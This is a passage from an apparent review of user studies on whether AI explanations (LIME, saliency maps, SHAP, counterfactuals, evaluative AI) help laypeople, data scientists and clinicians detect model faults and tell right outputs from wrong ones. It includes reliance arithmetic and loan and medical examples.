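Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's output had pulled their own estimates toward a high figure. In the fourth experiment, they dropped the guessing step and showed half of the 800 participants a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the price less when there was no warning. The warning led everyone to correct more and removed the difference between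 the groups.

The participants were laypeople working on one task with one kind of model, so the results don't show that transparency generally makes people worse at spotting errors. The researchers found the fault by reading the model's coefficients, which is how they knew what sort of apartment to invent. The formula helped them look for a weakness, but it distracted participants who were busy pricing apartments.

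### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

The best-known early evidence that explanations expose faults comes from the 2016 paper on LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

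"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of its predictions. Two were wrong: a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

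That is a large change, but the design can't show how much of it came from the explanations, because every student saw the plain photographs first and no comparison group looked at them twice without explanations. The fault was also unusually easy to find, because snow is easy to see and name, both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation.

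The same paper reports two other experiments with people who had no training in machine learning. Both used the classifier of online posts that relied on words from message headers. It scored 94% on posts from the same source, but only 57% on web pages about Christianity and atheism. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of the irrelevant words from the training data, and it scored 89% and 69% on the same two tests, so anyone who went by the usual test score would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion compared explanations from both classifiers for a handful of posts and were good at picking the one that worked better on the web pages.

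In the other experiment, crowdworkers read the explanations and marked words they thought the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Over three rounds this produced 250 classifiers, and on average they became more accurate on web pages the crowdworkers had never seen. Each person needed less than four minutes per round.

This is good evidence that non-experts can evaluate AI systems themselves. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and the task required no other expertise. However, participants already knew from the instructions what kind of thing to look for, since they had to choose the better of two classifiers or mark words that did not belong. A bank manager who has only one program to examine and does not suspect a particular fault has a harder job.

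### Suspected and unsuspected faults

If the manager suspects the program penalises people from one neighbourhood, she can try to confirm it by picking applicants from there and checking whether their explanations mention the address. But suppose one branch of the bank types dates in an unusual format, and the program has learned to treat that format as a sign of risk. She has no reason to pick applicants from that branch. Even if she comes across one, the explanation may list only "date of birth", which looks harmless. To discover this fault, she would need to see the right cases and have some way to recognise what was wrong with them.

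Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared the two tasks directly. They trained networks on images in which an irrelevant mark always went with one class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag on every X-ray of a child's hand from before puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could rely on the tag. Other networks learned from a striped pattern or a blurred background. To make sure that a network really depended on the mark, they measured

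$$P\bigl[f(x + c) = j \,\bigm|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

which is the probability that adding the mark $c$ to an image $x$ switches the network's output $f$ to the class $j$ that the mark went with. They called a network faulty if this was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every mark.

In the first part of the study, which involved no participants, the researchers used a similarity score to compare pairs of saliency maps. The score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When they gave the faulty bone-age network images with the tag, its maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. So a person who suspected the tag and tested images containing it could probably have confirmed the suspicion.

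A person who did not suspect the tag might only look at images without it. On such images, three of the four saliency methods gave similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 between the maps of the faulty network and those of a sound one, and the fourth gave 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no usable warning. The scores don't fully support this, because their rule of thumb treats a score below 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from three methods did look different between the two networks. But an engineer usually has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and an odd-looking map doesn't reveal what is wrong.

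The methods were also unreliable for confirming a suspected fault. When the researchers gave a sound network images with the tag, its maps often highlighted the tag even though the network was not using it. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background, which has no clear outline, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A manager who sees a suspicious input highlighted should therefore change that input and run the program again. The researchers used this test to establish which networks were faulty, and it requires access to the program but no explanation.

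The second part tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half had received an explicit hint that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
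|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without the hint, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Explanations lowered the median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw only predictions still rated the faulty model 4 when given the hint. Only the hint and TCAV together lowered the rating to 2.

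TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user defines, such as stripes. The user must think of the concept first, so TCAV is a tool for confirming suspicions. It worked only for visible marks.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a way to score every type of explanation method on detecting these correlations. A method could score well and still fail in practice if the people looking at its output missed the fault or did not understand what they saw.

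### Data scientists with standard tools

Data scientists should be better than laypeople at finding a system's faults, because they know what usually goes wrong with data and models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six of them about common problems in their work and then built six such problems into an exercise for eleven others at a large technology company. Each received census data, a model that predicted income, and one of two popular tools, SHAP or a display of a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can look at every curve.

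On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. For one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average in the data, as happens when someone fills in missing values carelessly. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Four of the eleven participants found the spike suspicious. Another noticed it but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

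More people seem to find a problem when the question points to it more directly. When the researchers asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, ten of the eleven participants saw the problem. When they asked only how type of employer related to income, one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names. The participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

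Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content of the charts. But few people in any group said they were suspicious of the model, the data or the tool, and only 18% rated the model's readiness to deploy as low. People with the GAM read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP, which is some evidence for inherently interpretable models.

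Neither part of that study included a group without tools, but *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024) did. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues asked 119 people who work with machine learning five multiple-choice questions about similar data and a model trained on it, such as which change to a person's details would flip the prediction. One group had only ordinary code and data. Two groups also had charts from a GAM or from SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards where they could edit cases and see the result.

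The group without tools answered 59% of the questions correctly, and the four groups with tools answered between 41% and 44%. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The group without tools spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while the others spent three to five. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. They had expected the dashboards to make people think harder, and the dashboards did take more effort than the plain charts, but the answers were no better.

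The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Every question included a wrong option designed to look right to someone glancing at the charts, and the group without tools saw such charts only if they asked for a hint. But real charts can mislead in the same way, and the group given charts could have written code to check, as the other group did.

### What the successes depend on

People trained in machine learning did not consistently do better. Crowdworkers who knew nothing about machine learning improved the newsgroup classifier, while data scientists missed most of the problems in the census exercise. In the 2024 experiment, more experience with machine learning or interpretability tools did not protect people from plausible wrong answers. Experience may help a little, since the earlier survey found that experienced data scientists were somewhat less likely to favour deploying a model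 after seeing nonsensical charts. Knowing the subject seems to matter more, as the crowdworkers could see which words in a post were out of place just by understanding what they meant.

Simplicity helps people predict a model, as the two-input price formula shows. Hase and Bansal found that LIME improved people's predictions for a table with a few meaningful columns, but they found no such gain for free text. Simplicity helped much less with finding faults. People who could read the price formula were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes than people who could not.

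The difference between suspected and unsuspected faults fits more of the results. Two of the experiments gave a hint to randomly chosen participants, and it helped in both, though in the dog breed experiment it helped only when combined with TCAV. The experiment with wolves and huskies is a partial exception, because nobody had told the students about the snow. People can evidently still find a fault they haven't been told about if it is visible in the cases they see and obviously irrelevant to the task, but the invented fault in the bank's date format meets neither condition.

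More recent evidence is also mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps sometimes improved people's performance but often had no effect or even made it worse. They helped more often when the task was about the AI than when it was about the image, which is mildly encouraging for system-level evaluation. The choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference.

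People may not read explanations at all. In an online study, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*) hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants tested on it missed it. They admit that they hid it too well, and it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. But people who skip explanations when they already agree with the output will rarely discover a fault that produces plausible outputs.

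Researchers were slow to test explanations on people, and most of their tests did not examine whether people could predict a system or find its faults. Kaur and colleagues cite a count of more than 100 peer-reviewed papers between 2018 and 2021 that tested AI outputs and explanations on people, but these studied decisions made with an AI's help. Few of the sources that Langer and colleagues reviewed had tested whether explanations help people judge a system's fairness.

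If people mostly find the faults they are looking for, a list of common problems could help them find more. The six interviews in the 2020 study were enough to produce such a list, and a manager with one could check the bank's program for each problem. She would still depend on whoever wrote the list and would miss any fault they had not thought of.

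## Whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones

Once the bank has adopted the program, the loan officer has a narrower job than the managers had. She sees one applicant, one recommendation and perhaps an explanation, and must decide whether to follow the recommendation. She may judge this correctly even if she could never find a general fault in the program, just as a driver can notice that a suggested route runs through a lake without knowing how the navigation app plans routes.

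In most experiments on this question, people make a series of decisions with an AI's advice. Some people also see explanations, and the researchers compare how often each group is right. A higher score in the group with explanations does not by itself show that the explanations helped people judge the advice, because scores can rise without any improvement in people's judgement.

### The arithmetic of reliance

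For a decision with two options, such as lending or refusing, the officer's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

where $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $a$ is the share of right advice she accepts and $b$ is the share of wrong advice she accepts. When there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer, which is why the formula contains $1-b$. A high $b$ is overreliance, and a low $a$ is underreliance. The gap $a-b$ is a simple measure of discrimination, or how well she tells right advice from wrong. It is 0 if she accepts both equally often and 1 if she never makes a mistake about the advice.

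Suppose the program is right 80% of the time, and the officer accepts 80% of its right advice ($a = 0.8$) and 60% of its wrong advice ($b = 0.6$). Her accuracy is 72%. The bank then adds explanations, which make her more likely to accept any advice, so $a$ rises to 0.9 and $b$ to 0.7. Her accuracy rises to 78%, although the gap between $a$ and $b$ is still 0.2. She gained six points by deferring more often to a program that is usually right, and she would have gained eight by accepting all of its advice.

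The same change in her behaviour has a different effect if the AI is less accurate:

| AI's accuracy | Officer's accuracy before ($a$ = 0.8, $b$ = 0.6) | Officer's accuracy after ($a$ = 0.9, $b$ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 52% | 48% |

Discrimination can also improve without changing accuracy. If explanations make the officer more suspicious, so that $a$ falls from 0.8 to 0.75 and $b$ from 0.6 to 0.4, then $a - b$ grows from 0.2 to 0.35. Her accuracy with the 80% program stays at 72%.

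Many researchers hope for complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This is a demanding standard when the AI is right 80% of the time, because an officer who rejects 10% of its right advice has to reject more than 40% of its wrong advice to do better than the AI alone.

Some researchers criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical loan applications with identical details and the same recommendation to lend. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under the usual definition accepting the advice was appropriate only in the first case, even though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of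 the two, their own judgment or the AI's, is more likely to be right given what is known at the time.

That standard is a fairer way to judge the officer's conduct, but it is a poor measure of how well she can evaluate advice, because she can meet it by accepting everything if the program is more accurate than she is. The rates $a$ and $b$ over many cases still show whether she can tell right advice from wrong, though unpredictable borrowers limit how large the gap between them can get.

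Recognizing wrong outputs isn't enough to find the right answer when there are many options. Fok and Weld describe two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right. The AI raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%. The gains are small because they still have to find the answer themselves after rejecting wrong advice.

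### The average effect

The most thorough summary of the experiments is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles, which Haag found by searching three databases and following up citations. Each study compared separate groups of people on a classification task, such as judging whether a mushroom was edible or a borrower would repay. Haag left out studies in which participants predicted the model's output, so the results are about how well people make these judgments with a model's help.

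The effects are standardised mean differences: the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the typical spread of accuracy among individuals.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
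| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only examples of similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, only counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.52 would move an average person to about the 70th percentile of the group that had no support, but it includes the effect of the AI's advice as well as the explanations. The effect of 0.09, based on about 7,700 participants, measures what explanations add to the advice. It would move an average person only to the 54th percentile of the group with plain advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions, but it covered only nine articles.

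Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by a standard checklist, which asks, for example, whether participants were properly randomised and whether researchers reported results selectively. The effect was 0.05 in studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. (Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only problem was the lack of a published plan, so some of the 17 low-risk studies may still have reported their results selectively.)

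The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance, and the interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. A newer experiment close to the bank's situation found a benefit. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each decide eight loan applications with no AI, plain AI advice, or advice with one of four styles of explanation. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy. Counterfactuals did, and people relied on the AI more when it was right, though they found counterfactuals harder to understand. This means $a$ in the formula went up, but whether discrimination improved also depends on how $b$ changed.

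Haag's estimates have a similar limitation. They measure accuracy, and explanations that simply made people more likely to follow the AI's advice would raise accuracy in any study where the AI was usually right. Haag could not check for this by comparing studies by the AI's accuracy, partly because many of them did not report the necessary data. A small positive average could therefore reflect no gain in people's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, or a larger gain partly offset by greater suspicion of right advice.

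Accuracy also doesn't measure how a person reached a decision or which mistakes remain. Haag describes a loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which explanations generally improved performance but also brought people's decisions closer to the model's biases. Haag notes that the meta-analysis also omits decision time, mental effort and long-term learning. The meta-analysis covers only classification, and its baseline combines advice with and without a confidence score.

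### Why people accept more advice of both kinds

In many early experiments, the AI was so much better than the participants that nobody could have seen complementary performance, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's advice and explanations 75%, and the AI alone 87%. The explanations seemed to help, but leaving the decisions to the AI would have been more accurate.

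In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words that LIME picked out or phrases that one of the researchers chose. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments.

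The researchers paid for each correct answer and set bonuses that nobody could reach by always agreeing with the AI. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights to explain the recommended answer gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores in any of the three tasks.

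People clearly had some ability to judge the advice, since they could not have beaten the AI otherwise. They could read the review and compare their own impression with the AI's confidence. The explanations added little to that ability and pushed people towards the recommended answer. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so both $a$ and $b$ went up.

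Highlights could lead people to accept a wrong output. If a review praises a book in its first sentence and condemns it in the last, an AI that wrongly calls the review positive will highlight the praise, and a hurried reader may not read as far as the criticism.

Better explanations of the same kind did not solve the problem. The phrases chosen by a person did not significantly improve on LIME's, so LIME's lack of faithfulness was probably not the main cause. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong, so even wrong recommendations came with a competent defence.

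Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the runner-up answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have doubted an answer without being able to find a better one, and they still had trouble spotting mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its recommendation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes in that task were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants relied on it less after seeing these obvious mistakes.

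*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, most of which measured trust by questionnaire, and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This could reflect well-placed trust. But if people trust a system more whether or not its advice is right, they will accept more of its wrong advice as well as more of its right advice.

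### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that these results arise because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, not because they can't help being swayed by an explanation. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a passage to judge an AI's explanation of it might as well answer the question without the AI, or accept the AI's answer.

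A rough version of the calculation is that checking pays when

$$(1-p)\,v > c$$

where $v$ is the value of getting the answer right and $c$ is the cost of checking. This assumes that checking always reveals a mistake and leads to the right answer, so it overstates the benefit. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, checking an answer worth 50 cents gains at most 10 cents on average, and checking an answer worth one cent gains at most a fifth of a cent.

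Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The researchers then varied how much effort the mazes took to solve. On 10 by 10 mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the path. It made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either, although the researchers had predicted one. At 50 by 50, where the maze was hard to solve, people who saw the path accepted wrong advice less often and were more accurate overall than people who saw only the recommendation.

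For other participants, the explanation described the same path in words ("left, up, right..."). These directions contained the information needed to find the mistake, but they did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. In another version, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted the wrong answers. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that overreliance can disappear when the mistake is obvious.

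In a study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower on mazes that paid 50 cents for a correct answer than on mazes that paid one cent. In the final study, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

These studies show that an explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones without any special effort to make them think. But the explanations were unusually favourable, because every wrong answer came with visible proof of the error and every participant knew what a wall meant. An officer who sees that "income" contributed 0.3 to an applicant's risk score has no such proof to look for, however much time or money she has.

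### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld generalize from this difference between mazes and loans, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. The AI does the search, so the person only has to check the result.

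The same style of explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a reliable encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights three enthusiastic phrases, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which could be negative.

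As support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations did not enable verification in 24 of these. In 21 of the 24, people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without explanations. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations did enable verification in the remaining five results, and people with the AI outperformed both in all five. These results came from trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive written arguments.

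Fok and Weld devised the theory to make sense of results like these, so the list, though striking, is not an independent test of it. They also had to decide which explanations enable verification, which isn't always obvious. For example, they count written arguments about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment and interactive arguments as verifiable in another. The comparison of highlighted paths with written directions is better evidence, because Vasconcelos and colleagues changed how easy the path was to check while keeping the path the same.

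If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less for judging a single output than it might seem. A person checks the highlighted path against the maze, so it does not matter how the AI found the exit. An explanation that misdescribes the model can still prove that an answer is right, but it would be of little use to the bank's managers, who want to know how the program will treat the next thousand applicants.

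On this theory, explanations should help little with lending decisions, because nobody can verify today that an applicant will repay over the next five years. Repayment depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as an illness or a factory closure. An explanation might still expose a serious mistake. If it shows that the program counted the applicant's income as £3,000 when her payslips show £30,000, the loan officer has good reason to distrust the score.

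Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations rarely raise performance much. An AI can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It can also be right despite bad reasons, and a person who spots them may reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids this mistake has to work out the decision from scratch.

### Making people think first

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, a designer can make checking easier or make acceptance harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried making acceptance harder. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement.

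Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation at once, one of them with a note of the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. A further group had no AI. The other three groups each had a form of cognitive forcing:

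- Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice before seeing it, and could then change their mind.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

People in the forcing groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the explanations immediately, but they still accepted some in cases where they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A bank would have to consider this before imposing such a design on its staff. A 30-second wait on each application would add half an hour to the day of an officer who handles 60.

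But forcing can reduce overreliance without helping people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also reduced people's reliance on correct suggestions. If $a$ and $b$ both fall by 10 points, the gap between them stays the same, and accuracy with a program that is right 80% of the time falls by six points. Explanations led Bansal and colleagues' participants to accept more advice, both right and wrong, and forcing may largely have the opposite effect. That would be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice. A bank might think bad loans do much more harm than wrongly refused ones, but a refused applicant would probably disagree.

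Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing was most useful to people with a high "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They worried that such designs would widen the gap between people who already do well with complex software and people who don't. Later results are less clear. Need for cognition did not significantly change the benefit of explanations in the hardest mazes, and Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low scores in their loan experiment. Neither experiment used forcing, however, so the trait may matter mainly when a design demands extra effort.

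### Evidence instead of advice

Tim Miller proposes a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). When a system recommends an answer and then justifies it, the person's attention becomes fixed on that answer. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the system doesn't have to recommend anything. The person chooses a hypothesis to consider, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better for decisions at large scale.

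One way to produce such evidence is a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a fact $e$ and a hypothesis $h$, it is

$$W = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The top of the fraction is how common the fact is when the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how common it is when the hypothesis is false. Suppose 30% of people who default had a late payment on record when they applied, but only 10% of people who repay did. A late payment then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 80% of repayers had a steady job, a steady job has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. An applicant with both has a total of about 0.4. If 20% of all applicants default, her risk is about 27%. (Adding the weights assumes that the two facts are independent among defaulters and among repayers.)

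Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Towards the New XAI*, which they believe was the first controlled comparison of evaluative AI with other designs. In two experiments, people recruited online judged whether the price of houses in Ames, Iowa, was low, medium or high, using six facts about each house, such as its age and construction quality. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without a prediction.

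Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was, and the researchers scored them on both correctness and confidence. The evaluative group made better decisions than the other two. It relied less on wrong predictions than the group that saw predictions, with slightly more underreliance. This is more encouraging than the results for cognitive forcing, because accuracy went up while overreliance went down.

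The experiments leave some doubt about why the evaluative approach worked. Because each price was equally common in the data, the model's hidden prediction was the price with the greatest total weight of evidence. A participant who could see the evidence for all three prices could often have worked out what the model would recommend. Le and colleagues also report that people in the evaluative group focused more on the evidence and less on their own knowledge. That could be a weakness when the evidence is misleading, because people often use their own knowledge to spot a wrong answer.

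The study also had no group that saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues found this simple display hard to improve on, even when they showed reasons for the two most likely answers. Evaluative AI did better than a recommendation with an explanation, but may not do better than one with a confidence score.

Lending would be a harder case for evaluative AI than house prices. If the only hypotheses are that the applicant will repay and that she won't, any evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other. Showing both sides then adds nothing to a single list of positive and negative weights, and the only difference is that evaluative AI leaves out the recommendation. It seems better suited to decisions with several plausible answers, such as a diagnosis, and *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool for images of possible skin cancers.

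More recent work offers some support for the idea that experts want to test outputs against their own judgement. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian hospital project for 18 months. They found that clinicians became willing to trust a model's predictions when they could compare them in detail with their own assessments, but they did not measure whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

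The results for remedies in general are mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, instead of only asking how much they trusted the AI. They counted seven with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. The experiments are hard to compare because they used different measures, and 20 of the 22 tested novices. An experienced loan officer may know things about borrowers that these participants did not, and so could have more to check an explanation against.

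## Clinicians as evaluators, and the American rule that relies on them

Doctors know a great deal about the subjects medical AI systems advise them on, even if they know little about AI. If lay users judge advice badly mainly because they don't know the subject, explanations should help doctors more. US law already relies on a similar assumption. It exempts some medical software from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis of the software's recommendations for themselves.

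### Doctors and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. Two cases came without AI as a baseline, according to HealthDay (2023), a medical news service. Six others came with a prediction from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations, which were based on medical images.

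Clinicians who saw the standard model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline. This gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't measure what the explanations added. The biased model's predictions made clinicians 11.3 points less accurate, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A doctor asked directly whether low bone density causes respiratory failure would presumably have said no. The crowdworkers who noticed that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism knew less about their subject, but they were looking for words that didn't belong, while the clinicians were looking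 for a diagnosis. The clinicians may also not have understood what the highlighting meant, and Jabbour concluded that explanation tools need to be clearer.

Experience only partly protects clinicians against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The effect in actual screening may be much smaller, because real systems make far fewer mistakes and no patient's health depended on these ratings.

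### Two studies of melanoma

Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look like a harmless mole. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own vocabulary. It looks for features such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that are typical of melanoma. It names these features for the doctor and outlines them on the image. The last step is inherently interpretable because the diagnosis follows from the features, but a neural network still decides whether each feature is present.

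The 116 participants, all but one of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw its explanation as well in the third. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant (P = 0.34).

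The explanations had a clearer effect on the doctors' attitudes. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance.

From these figures, one can estimate whether the doctors became better at telling right advice from wrong. As before, let $a$ be the share of right advice they accepted and $b$ the share of wrong advice. The AI was right on about 81% of the test images, so with plain advice

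$$0.771 \approx 0.81\,a + 0.19 \times 0.63$$

which makes $a$ about 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.82 with explanations. So $a$ rose by about 2 points while $b$ rose by about 5, and the gap between them shrank from 0.17 to 0.14. That change is too small to show that explanations made the doctors' judgement worse, but there is no sign that they improved it.

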